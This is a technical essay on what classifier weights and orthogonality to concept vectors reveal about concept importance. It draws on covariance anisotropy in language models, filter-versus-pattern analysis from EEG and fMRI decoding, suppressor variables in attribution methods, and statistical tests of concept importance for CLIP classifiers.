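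The bound rises quickly with the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. To keep every orthogonal pair below a correlation of 0.1, the largest variance can exceed the smallest by no more than 22%. A ratio of 3 allows a correlation of 0.5, and a ratio of 199 allows 0.99.

Vectors that are not orthogonal come under a more general inequality, which Lin and Sinnamon trace to Bauer and Householder. If the cosine between the vectors is a, and χ stands for (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), the correlation lies between

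(a − χ)/(1 − aχ) and (a + χ)/(1 + aχ).

A cosine well away from zero can also be hard to interpret. With κ = 9, a cosine of 0.5 is compatible with any correlation from −0.5 to 0.93. Knowing only κ and the cosine, one can be sure of the correlation's sign only if the cosine's absolute value exceeds χ, which is 0.8 here.

For a particular concept vector of length 1, one can replace the bound by an exact maximum. The highest squared correlation that any orthogonal classifier can have with the concept score is

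1 − 1 / ((cᵀΣc)(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)),

provided that Σ has an inverse Σ⁻¹. The first factor is the variance of the concept score. The reciprocal of the second is the variance left over after predicting the concept score linearly from everything orthogonal to c. For c = (1, 0) in the example, these variances are 1 and 0.36, so the maximum is √0.64 = 0.8. For an eigenvector they are equal and the maximum is zero.

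### Unequal variances in model representations

How badly the inference can fail in practice depends on how unequal the eigenvalues of Σ are for real networks. Researchers have long described language models' representations as anisotropic. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have representations with high cosine similarity. This evidence does not by itself show that the eigenvalues are unequal, because a mean far from the origin can be enough to put the vectors in a narrow cone, and Σ does not depend on the mean.

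Many studies find that the covariance eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, follow a power law, with the eigenvalue of rank k roughly proportional to 1/k^α for some exponent α. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites reports of this pattern in a wide range of neural systems, including large language models. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters and fitted exponents to bands of ranks, such as 100 to 200 in their 12-layer models. The exponents they plot for early training lie between roughly 0.6 and 1, so the variance falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over a band in which the rank doubles. By Wielandt's inequality, orthogonal vectors confined to such a band can have scores with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.33, even though the band excludes the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

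The eigenvalues differ much more across the whole spectrum. Suppose α = 1 holds for every rank in a 768-dimensional space. The first eigenvalue is then nine times the ninth, so the plane of those two eigenvectors contains an exact copy of the two-dimensional example. The ratio κ is 768, and the highest correlation over all orthogonal pairs is 0.997.

Worst cases may be rare, so less extreme ones matter too. For a randomly drawn concept vector c, the formula for the exact maximum gives a correlation of about 0.85 for the best-placed orthogonal classifier. If the classifier's direction is also random, apart from being orthogonal to c, the typical correlation is roughly 1/√D, where D is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. D measures how many directions effectively share the variance. In this illustration D is only about 32, and typical correlations are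 about 0.15 to 0.18. In an isotropic population, all of these correlations would be zero.

The problem is worse for steeper spectra. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) calculates that once α exceeds about 1.2, fewer than 10% of the directions carry 80% of the variance. Actual classifiers and concept vectors are trained to detect particular things rather than drawn at random, so their correlation can be well above or below these typical values.

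The design of a network can also force an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to be zero. Many transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a step called LayerNorm. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so that they sum to zero for every input, and rescales the result to a standard size. It then multiplies coordinate i by a learned number γᵢ and adds another learned number. Dividing each output coordinate by its γᵢ and adding up the results therefore gives the same total for every input, so the direction with entries 1/γᵢ has zero variance.

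Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, tested this on nine transformer designs that use LayerNorm. With random initial weights, the direction of least variance matched the predicted one with a cosine of at least 0.9999 in all nine. Training produced further directions with almost no variance. The predicted direction did not appear in five models that use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

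If H has no variance along some direction, κ is infinite and the bound equals 1, and vectors that reach the bound are easy to construct. Let v be the unit vector along that direction and u any unit vector orthogonal to it along which H does vary. Set w = u + v and c = u − v. Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. But v·H is constant, so both scores equal u·H plus a constant, and their correlation is 1. The classifier still does not rely on the concept as defined by c, because moving h along c raises u·h and lowers v·h by the same amount, which leaves w·h unchanged, although no input ever produces the change in v·h.

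A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would avoid this extreme, because a component along v would increase the penalty without improving the probe's predictions. This doesn't apply to concept vectors from other sources, such as a text encoder or a different layer.

Measuring κ itself is hard for real representations because estimating the smallest eigenvalues takes a lot of data. A covariance matrix estimated from n inputs has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of the population distribution. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used whitened cosines to remove the effects of anisotropy when comparing directions in two language models, whose representations have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. With 2,048 inputs or fewer, even the smaller model's estimated Σ would have a zero eigenvalue, which would make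 the estimated κ infinite whatever its true value.

The correlation between two particular scores is much easier to estimate, because one can compute both scores for a sample of inputs and correlate them without estimating Σ. With 600 independent inputs and a true correlation near zero, the standard error is about 0.04.

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) plots the statistics of raw activations and finds unequal variances and substantial covariances between dimensions. *EigenTrack* (2025), which describes a method for detecting hallucinations, argues instead that LayerNorm and common training methods leave language model activations with a mean near zero and only weak correlations across dimensions. But LayerNorm standardises the coordinates within each vector. It does not fix how a coordinate varies across inputs or how two coordinates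 vary together, which are the quantities in Σ.

Variances are also likely to be unequal in any network that represents concepts along directions. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that full isotropy is not always compatible with clustered representations and linear classification. Suppose half the inputs contain a concept, and the average representation with it differs from the average without it by a vector δ. This difference alone adds a quarter of δ's squared length to the variance along δ, and nothing to the variance in directions orthogonal to δ. Σ is therefore not isotropic unless the variation within the two groups happens to offset this. If the groups are far enough apart for a linear classifier to separate them cleanly, the scores along δ also have two peaks, so the population is not Gaussian.

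## Brain recordings: why classifier weights differ from signal patterns

Brain recordings also have strongly correlated coordinates, and neuroscientists have had to work out what a linear classifier's weights mean in such data. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each electrode or voxel is a channel, and the readings from all channels at one moment form a vector that corresponds to the representation H.

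Researchers often train a classifier to tell two conditions apart, such as imagining left-hand or right-hand movement, and then plot its weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a channel can have a large weight without any relevant signal, or a small weight despite a strong signal. Large weights are therefore not reliable evidence that a region is involved, although they are commonly read that way. A surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

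### A channel that records only noise

Suppose channel 1 records a signal S plus noise N, and channel 2 records the same noise alone:

H₁ = S + N, H₂ = N.

The signal S is 1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and the noise N might be the heartbeat. The weight vector w = (1, −1) gives the score H₁ − H₂ = S, which identifies the condition perfectly. If N is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 and is independent of S, a classifier that uses only channel 1 is right 69% of the time, and one that uses only channel 2 is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

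The classifier's score equals S, which is independent of N, so its output is independent of everything channel 2 records. A weight map would still mark both channels as equally important, because the two weights have the same size. If the concept is "activity in channel 2", with c = (0, 1), the cosine between w and c is −0.71, yet the concept has no marginal importance. Teneggi and Sulam proved that this can happen using a population built by hand, but here it results from training a classifier to be as accurate as possible.

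Channel 2 is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a classifier cancel noise in another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model gives age a weight to subtract that baseline. Brain activity just before a stimulus can also be a suppressor. A classifier that detects the brain's response to the stimulus may subtract this earlier activity, and its weights then seem to show a response that begins before the stimulus.

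A channel can also contain the signal and still get zero weight. If channel 1 records S without noise and channel 2 records S + N, the best weights are (1, 0). These weights are orthogonal to c = (0, 1), but the score has a correlation of 0.45 with channel 2 because both contain S.

In practice a classifier can rarely cancel the noise completely. Haufe and colleagues constructed a two-channel example in which the readings in each condition are jointly Gaussian, with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between the conditions on average. The covariance matrix within each condition has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate classifier for such data, multiplies the difference between the two means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Its weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight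 of the informative one.

In the simulated sample, the correlation with the condition was 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the classifier's score. Channel 2's population correlation is zero, so its 0.04 is sampling error. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 reduces the variance within each condition from 1.02 to 0.42. With equally frequent conditions, this raises the accuracy from 93% to 99%. The score's covariance with channel 2 within each condition is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. Because the data are Gaussian and channel 2 has the same distribution in both conditions, the score is independent of channel 2, even though the classifier gives that channel more weight than channel 1.

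### Converting weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for a weight vector that extracts a quantity from data, and "pattern" for the strength and sign with which that quantity appears in each channel. In the first example, the signal's filter is (1, −1) and its pattern is (1, 0).

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, use the same two channels to explain why filters depend so much on noise. The noise appears equally in both channels, so it moves H along (1, 1), and a filter that cancels it must be orthogonal to (1, 1). In two dimensions, this fixes the filter's direction regardless of the signal. If the noise were twice as strong in channel 2, it would move H along (1, 2), and the filter would turn to (1, −½). If instead the signal also appeared in channel 2 at half strength, the filter would become (2, −2), which is longer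 but points the same way.

Given a filter w and the covariance matrix Σ, one can calculate the pattern. We write the deviation of H from its mean μ as a multiple of the score's deviation plus a remainder:

H − μ = a(w·H − w·μ) + ε.

The vector a is the pattern, and we require every coordinate of ε to be uncorrelated with the score, so that a accounts for everything the score can predict linearly. Taking the covariance of coordinate i with the score removes ε and leaves

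Cov(Hᵢ, w·H) = aᵢ Var(w·H).

The left-hand side is Σᵢ₁w₁ + … + Σᵢ_d w_d, the i-th entry of Σw. Therefore

a = Σw / Var(w·H),

so the pattern is Σw up to scale. In the first example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). In the Gaussian example, the covariance matrix over both conditions together has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0). Both patterns leave out the suppressor.

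The conversion also corrects the test for orthogonality, and converting either the classifier's weight vector or the concept vector is enough. The classifier's score and a concept score have covariance wᵀΣc, so they are uncorrelated exactly when the concept vector is orthogonal to the classifier's pattern.

A single filter's weights w are proportional to its pattern Σw exactly when w is an eigenvector of Σ, which can happen even if the channels are correlated. This slightly corrects Haufe and colleagues, who write that one can interpret filter weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated channels guarantee only that a weight is zero where the pattern is zero, because Σw then multiplies each weight by its channel's variance. But an accurate classifier's weights have no general reason to be an eigenvector of Σ, and Haufe and colleagues point out that channels in real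 brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

When several scores are extracted together, using the columns of a matrix W as filters, the patterns are the columns of ΣWS⁻¹, where S is the scores' covariance matrix. If the scores are correlated, each score's pattern depends on which other scores are included, much as a concept's conditional importance depends on which other concepts are included.

### The difference of means and a yes-or-no label

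So far the concept has been a score computed from H. Researchers often care more about a human label A, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A simple result for such labels holds for every covariance matrix.

Let p be the share of inputs with the concept, m₁ the average representation with it and m₀ the average without it. The average of H over all inputs is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and the average of the product of A and H is pm₁, since inputs without the concept contribute nothing. Hence

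Cov(H, A) = pm₁ − p(pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The pattern of the label is therefore proportional to the difference of means, δ = m₁ − m₀. Because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances,

Cov(w·H, A) = w·Cov(H, A) = p(1 − p)(w·δ).

If both groups are non-empty, this is zero exactly when w·δ = 0. So a classifier's weight vector is orthogonal to the difference of means if and only if its score is uncorrelated with the label. The derivation doesn't require H to be Gaussian or its coordinates to have equal variances. Σ doesn't appear in it because the two averages already reflect the correlations between coordinates.

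For "road" in the original collection of 100 photographs, where w·δ is 0.6, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, the same covariance as before. With 25 photographs of each kind, the difference of means becomes (0, 1), so the inner product is zero, and so is the covariance. The probe's weights point along (0, 1) in both collections, so they don't reflect this change.

Orthogonality to a probe's weights has no such meaning. A probe trained by linear discriminant analysis has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and whether w is orthogonal to this vector does not, in general, determine whether it is orthogonal to δ. The table compares four classifiers using the Gaussian example of Haufe and colleagues, where the probe's weights are (1, 2) and the difference of means is (3, 0).

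| Classifier's weights | Cosine with probe's weights | Cosine with difference of means | Correlation with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.83 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| (0, 1) | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier (2, −1) identifies the condition 90% of the time, even though it is exactly orthogonal to the best possible probe. The classifier (0, 1) performs at chance despite having a cosine of 0.89 with that probe. A cosine of zero with δ does mean zero correlation between the score and the condition, but the size of a nonzero cosine doesn't rank classifiers by correlation, because the correlation also depends on the variance of the score.

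Converting this probe into a pattern gives ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. Subtracting the two averages therefore gives the same pattern without a probe, and Haufe and colleagues accept that for such classifiers the pattern adds nothing to an analysis of each channel by itself. Many probes, however, are trained with a penalty on large weights. With the common squared penalty, the weights of the corresponding least-squares probe are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty strength. As λ grows, their direction moves from Σ⁻¹δ towards δ. The meaning of a small cosine with a probe can thus depend on a training setting that papers may mention only briefly.

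The result applies to the label, not to the score δ·H, which uses the difference of means δ as a concept vector. The output of the classifier (0, 1) in the table is uncorrelated with the label, but its correlation with δ·H is −0.43 because δ·H also contains the noise that channel 1 shares with channel 2.

### Equal averages with unequal spreads

For a yes-or-no label, zero correlation means only that the average score is the same with and without the concept. The scores may still be more spread out in one group than in the other. Suppose they are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 without the concept and 3 with it. The score and the label are uncorrelated, but a classifier that answers "yes" to scores above 2 does so for 25% of inputs with the concept and 2% of those without. With a threshold of 0, it would answer "yes" to half of each group.

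Brain rhythms can produce such cases. The voltage of an oscillation swings above and below zero, so a condition that strengthens the oscillation widens the spread of the readings but can leave their average unchanged. The change would then be absent from the difference of means in raw voltage but would appear as a difference in the rhythm's power, which is based on squared voltages.

If H is Gaussian within each group and both groups have the same covariance matrix, every linear score is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. When w·δ = 0, the score's averages are also equal, so its distribution is the same in both groups, and both the score and the yes-or-no answer are independent of the label. Linear discriminant analysis makes the same assumption. For trained networks one has to check it, for instance by comparing histograms of the two groups' scores.

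### Filters and patterns in simulations and recordings

To see how misleading weights would be with more channels, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the condition appeared in both upper corners. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared its weights with the signal's true pattern.

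The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty on the weights, 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and 0.76 with a squared penalty. Converting the weights into patterns raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. Sparseness makes a map easier to read but does not remove suppressors that the classifier needs.

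Nobody knows the true pattern in real recordings, but we can check whether an estimated pattern is physically plausible, because a small patch of active brain tissue produces a smooth voltage distribution over the scalp. The researchers took a five-minute EEG of a person resting with closed eyes and extracted five components with strong alpha rhythms (8 to 13 cycles per second). A single source inside the brain reproduced each component's pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. For the filters, the best correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56. All five filters had their largest weights at electrodes over the middle of the head, although three of the rhythms came from the back, where the visual areas are.

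Patterns also have limits, because if two brain processes tend to be active together, the pattern of one will include channels that record only the other. Haufe and colleagues defend this by arguing that the processes really are statistically dependent. They add that data analysis alone cannot show whether the brain or the design of the experiment links them. Similarly, a pattern for "road" that includes wheels is correct in that it reflects a real statistical dependence.

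### Explanation methods and suppressors

Weight maps are the simplest case of feature attribution, which assigns an importance to each of a model's input features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested popular attribution methods on 8 × 8 pixel images with the same arrangement of signal and distractor. They counted a pixel as truly important if it was statistically associated with the class, and measured how well each method ranked such pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

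At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost always right, so their mistakes can't explain bad attributions. The pattern-based methods approached a perfect score. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did moderately well. Some methods, including permutation importance, gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

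The two-channel example shows why shuffling fails here. If we shuffle channel 2 across measurements, the classifier subtracts the wrong noise, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 64%. Channel 2 then looks important only because shuffling creates combinations of readings that never occur in the data.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) replaced the simulation with formulas for two features. The first contains the label, 1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s₁. The second, the suppressor, contains only noise, with standard deviation s₂. The correlation between the two noises is r. The best weights are proportional to (1, −rs₁/s₂), so the suppressor's weight can be larger in magnitude than the first feature's by any factor if s₂ is small enough.

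When the second feature has the value x, the first averages r(s₁/s₂)x. Their average contributions to the score cancel, so the average score is the same for every x. Methods that use this average assign the suppressor no importance, and so does the pattern. Gradients, LIME, permutation importance, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to an input that reverses the answer) all assign it some importance.

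SHAP assigns importance to suppressors even in the version that accounts for correlations between features. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which one could learn the features. Learning the suppressor first gives no information about the score, but learning it after the other feature shows how much of that feature is noise. The Shapley value therefore mixes marginal and conditional importance, and a suppressor has only conditional importance.

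### The defence of weights, and a milder experiment

A suppressor's weight is still useful because it accurately describes what the model computes. In the two-channel example, if the second electrode comes loose and reads zero, the noise in channel 1 is no longer cancelled and accuracy drops from 100% to 69%. Someone maintaining a brain-controlled wheelchair would want to know this, and they could learn it from the weight of −1 but not from the pattern (1, 0).

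Critics of weight maps largely accept this point. Kindermans and colleagues describe the weights as showing how to extract the signal, not what the signal is. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful when debugging a model, but they object that people also want explanations for other purposes. In the 2026 article, Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model is exploiting the attribute or subtracting the attribute's effect from another feature so that the output doesn't depend on it.

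Changing the reading of channel 2 alone changes the classifier's score. Changing the heartbeat that causes the noise does not, because it moves both channels together along (1, 1), and w·(1, 1) = 0. The classifier's orthogonality to the noise's pattern therefore shows how the score responds to the heartbeat. The weights show how the classifier relies on each channel, so it is a mistake to use a weight map to answer a question about the brain.

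It is less clear how often the mistake matters in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the published examples had unusually weak signals. They used five minutes of electrocorticography (recordings from electrodes implanted inside the skull) from one patient with epilepsy at rest. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to one of them, so the noise was real but they knew where the signal was. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels that carried it from 2 to all 38.

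The weights of a support vector machine, another common linear classifier, resembled the added signal fairly well. The average cosine between them was 0.66 across individual time points and 0.84 across channels. Channels without the signal ranked above channels with it only when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each channel separately, which others often treat as ground truth, also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable stand-in for the signal, but that it is hard to know when.

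The result fits the theory better than it may seem to. The researchers had 116 trials and 38,038 features, one for each channel at each millisecond. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training trials, with positive coefficients for one condition and negative coefficients for the other. A strong signal added to every trial of one condition therefore dominates the sum and pulls the weights towards the difference of means. In linear discriminant analysis with plentiful data, by contrast, the weights point along Σ⁻¹δ, and this direction stays the same however strong the signal is. The researchers also added the signal without regard to the correlations in the noise, and they studied only one patient. Their experiment shows that misleading weights are not inevitable, but not how common they are in other data.

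### Non-linear models and vision networks

A deep network has no single weight vector from input to output, so the conversion Σw does not apply directly, and Kindermans and colleagues applied it to each neuron separately. In the image network VGG16, directions learned from data captured more of the information about each neuron's output than the neuron's own weight vector did. This suggests that weights inside deep networks also serve largely to cancel distractors.

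*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) instead converts explanations of single inputs. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around an input, as LIME does. It then carries out the step from w to Σw locally, by computing the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output over the training data, counting data near the input more heavily.

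One example has three features, S₁ + N, S₂ − N and N, and a label that depends on whether S₁ and S₂ have the same sign. The ideal classifier recovers S₁S₂ by multiplying (S₁ + N) − N by (S₂ − N) + N. Its linear approximation around a given input has weights proportional to (S₂, S₁, S₁ − S₂), so the noise feature usually gets some weight. But these weights are always orthogonal to (1, −1, 1), the direction in which the noise moves the features, so the noise has zero covariance with the linear output.

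That last step uses the covariances of the whole population. Giving nearby data more weight generally changes those covariances and makes the noise correlated with S₁ and S₂, so the cancellation is exact only if the neighbourhood is very wide. In the simulation, the noise feature's importance was almost zero.

On test images with known shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal beat the other methods when the classes were not linearly separable. The exception was a task with shifted and rotated shapes in correlated noise, where simple edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also say the method needs enough training data near each input, and images aligned so that a given position means the same thing in all of them. Ordinary photographs may not meet these requirements.

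In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn two vectors for each concept inside a vision network, without labels. The decoding direction is a filter that detects the concept in the representation of an image patch, and the encoding direction is the concept's pattern. The method recovered the true pairs in tests on synthetic data.

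They calculate a concept's contribution to a class from both the filter and the encoding direction. The filter measures how much of the concept a patch contains, and the inner product of the class's weight vector with the encoding direction measures how much each unit of the concept adds to the class score. For the concept to contribute nothing, the classifier must therefore be orthogonal to the encoding direction, not to the filter, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "cat" and "happy".

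Doumanoglou and colleagues say that the encoding direction can be used to measure how changing the concept affects the prediction. This holds if the rest of the representation varies independently of the concept, as their model of the data assumes. When concepts occur together, a direction estimated from covariances for one concept also includes the others. In the photographs, moving along the pattern for "road" also adds wheels, which raises the classifier's score, although adding a road alone would not change it.

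## CLIP image classifiers: testing whether predictions depend on a concept

In brain recordings, a classifier's weights come from training on labelled data. With CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, researchers can create both the classifier and the concept vector from text. To classify dogs, they encode "a photo of a dog" and use the result as the weight vector w, so the class score is w·h. They encode the word "stick" in the same way to get a concept vector c. CLIP scales all these vectors to length 1.

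The inner product w·c is then the cosine similarity between two phrases. It measures only how similarly CLIP encodes them, not how important sticks are to the dog classifier or how often dogs and sticks appear together in photographs.

Exact orthogonality is also rare in CLIP. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports inner products between the text vectors of different concepts from a list of 4,751. The mean was 0.69 and the standard deviation was 0.07, so zero is almost ten standard deviations below the mean. In practice, people are therefore more likely to dismiss a concept because its inner product is low than because it is zero.

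The same paper contains evidence that these inner products make poor concept weights. Suppose we score a class by multiplying each of an image's concept scores by that concept's inner product with the class's weights, then adding the results. On 100 ImageNet classes, scoring this way identified 1.3% of images from the classes used for fitting and none from the others. After the researchers trained the concept vectors to reproduce CLIP's scores, the same method identified 67% of images from the classes used for fitting and 69% from the others.

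### Class probabilities depend on every class

CLIP converts class scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_k = exp(s w_k·h) / (exp(s w₁·h) + exp(s w₂·h) + …),

where s is a constant of about 100. Every class's weights appear in the denominator, so orthogonality to one class's weights does not fix that class's probability, even when h moves along c and nothing else changes. Suppose there are two classes, "dog" and "cat", with equal scores, and c has an inner product of 0 with the dog weights and 0.1 with the cat weights. Moving h by 0.1 along c leaves the dog score unchanged and raises the cat score by 0.01. Multiplied by 100, that is enough to lower the probability of "dog" from 50% to 27%.

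One can make a class's weight vector orthogonal to a concept's unit vector c without changing any probability. Subtracting the same vector from every class's weights changes all of an image's scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels. If that vector is (w₁·c)c, class 1's new weights are orthogonal to c. Moving an image's embedding along c leaves a class's probability unchanged from every starting point only if all the classes' weights have the same inner product with c.

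Because h is scaled to length 1, moving it along c and then rescaling it initially changes the class score at the rate w·c − (w·h)(c·h). This rate is usually nonzero even when w·c = 0.

### Three null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a statement that a statistical test treats as true until the data contradict it strongly enough. Teneggi and Sulam use three null hypotheses to express that a concept is unimportant. Let Ŷ be the classifier's output, Z_j the score of concept j, and Z₋ⱼ the scores of all the other concepts on the user's list. In their CLIP experiments, the classifier is linear.

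The marginal null hypothesis is that Ŷ and Z_j are independent, and the conditional one is that they are independent given Z₋ⱼ.

The local null hypothesis is about a single image. We choose a set S of other concepts and draw random representations whose scores for those concepts match the image's. We then draw representations that also match the image's score for concept j. Concept j is locally unimportant, given S, if the classifier's output has the same distribution in both cases.

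For example, some photographs in the original collection of 100 have a road but no wheels. If S is empty, the test for one of them compares all photographs, of which the classifier answers "yes" to 50%, with those that have a road, of which it answers "yes" to 80%, so the road is locally important. If S contains "wheels", both groups consist of photographs without wheels and the classifier always answers "no", so the road is locally unimportant. The result for one photograph therefore depends on S and on the rest of the collection.

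### Betting against independence

To test the marginal hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam use a test from *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022). It works like a series of bets against independence, starting with a wealth of 1 and using two new images in each round.

1. Compute the output and the concept score for both images, giving the pairs (ŷ₁, z₁) and (ŷ₂, z₂).
2. Swap the concept scores to obtain (ŷ₁, z₂) and (ŷ₂, z₁). If the output and the concept are independent, the swapped pairs are exactly as likely as the real ones.
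3. Use earlier images to calculate a number ρ for each of the four pairs. It is positive for combinations that have occurred more often than independence would predict, and negative for those that have occurred less often.
4. Calculate the payoff κ = tanh(ρ(ŷ₁, z₁) + ρ(ŷ₂, z₂) − ρ(ŷ₁, z₂) − ρ(ŷ₂, z₁)). The function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.
5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction of the wealth staked, chosen before seeing the two images.
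6. Reject independence if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. Otherwise continue with two more images.

Under independence, swapping the scores reverses the sign of κ without changing the probability of the data, so the average payoff is zero and no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. This bound covers all rounds together, so the test can stop as soon as the wealth reaches the threshold, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

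The number ρ depends on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two values are. For a pair (ŷ, z), ρ is the average of k(ŷᵢ, ŷ)k(zᵢ, z) over earlier images i, minus the product of the separate averages of k(ŷᵢ, ŷ) and k(zᵢ, z).

For the photographs, we can let k be 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. If the output is the yes-or-no answer and the concept score shows whether there is a road, then ρ("yes", road) = 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15. The value is also 0.15 for "no" without a road, and −0.15 for the other two combinations. A swap has an effect only if the two photographs differ in both respects. Pairing a photograph that has both wheels and a road with one that has neither gives a payoff of tanh(0.6) = 0.54. Pairing one that has only wheels with one that has only a road gives −0.54. If we draw at random with replacement, the first pairing occurs in 32% of rounds and the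 second in 2%. If we stake everything each time, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.54, so seven wins without a loss are enough to pass 20. Rejection then typically takes about 25 rounds, or 50 photographs. With 25 photographs of each kind, wins and losses would be equally likely. The real test takes longer to reject because ρ must be learned during the test and the first stake is zero.

The choice of kernel determines which kinds of dependence the test can detect. With the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, the payoff simplifies to the tanh of (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)(z₁ − z₂) times the covariance estimated so far. This test can't detect dependence between uncorrelated scores, such as the coordinates of a random point on a sphere. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel decreases smoothly with the distance between a and b, and a test that uses it can detect any dependence given enough data.

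Testing many concepts raises the risk of false alarms, so Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first concept they accept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third 133, and the twentieth 20. They rank concepts by how quickly each one passes. In their experiments, weaker dependence took longer to detect, but they have no general guarantee about how long a concept takes to pass.

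### The conditional and local tests

Teneggi and Sulam test the conditional hypothesis by adapting the conditional randomization test, which Candès, Fan and colleagues developed in *Panning for Gold* (2016) for problems such as finding the genetic variants related to a disease. Swapping scores between images would not be valid here, because it would also break the link between a concept and the other concepts. Instead, for each image, the test draws a substitute score for concept j from its distribution among images with the same other scores, without using the classifier's output. If the output is conditionally independent of the concept, replacing the real score with the substitute doesn't change the joint distribution of the output and all the scores, so betting on the difference is again a fair game.

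The local test bets on the difference between the two groups of outputs in the local hypothesis. Teneggi and Sulam first sample a complete set of concept scores that matches the image's scores on the chosen concepts. To stay close to real photographs, they then find the real image whose scores are nearest to that set and run the classifier on that image's representation.

### What a zero coefficient means

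A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from concept scores alone, usually through a linear layer. Researchers can also turn an existing network into a post-hoc bottleneck by fitting such a layer to its concept scores. The layer's coefficients seem to show directly which concepts matter. Teneggi and Sulam remark that in a linear model Ŷ = β₁Z₁ + … + β_m Z_m, the coefficients show conditional importance, which is the rule applied earlier to "wheels" and "road".

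Once the other scores are known, every term in the sum except β_j Z_j is fixed. If β_j is zero, the output is fixed too, so Z_j adds no information about it. If β_j is not zero and Z_j can still vary, the output varies with it. Candès and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logistic regression and related models, in which the outcome is random and its distribution depends on such a sum.

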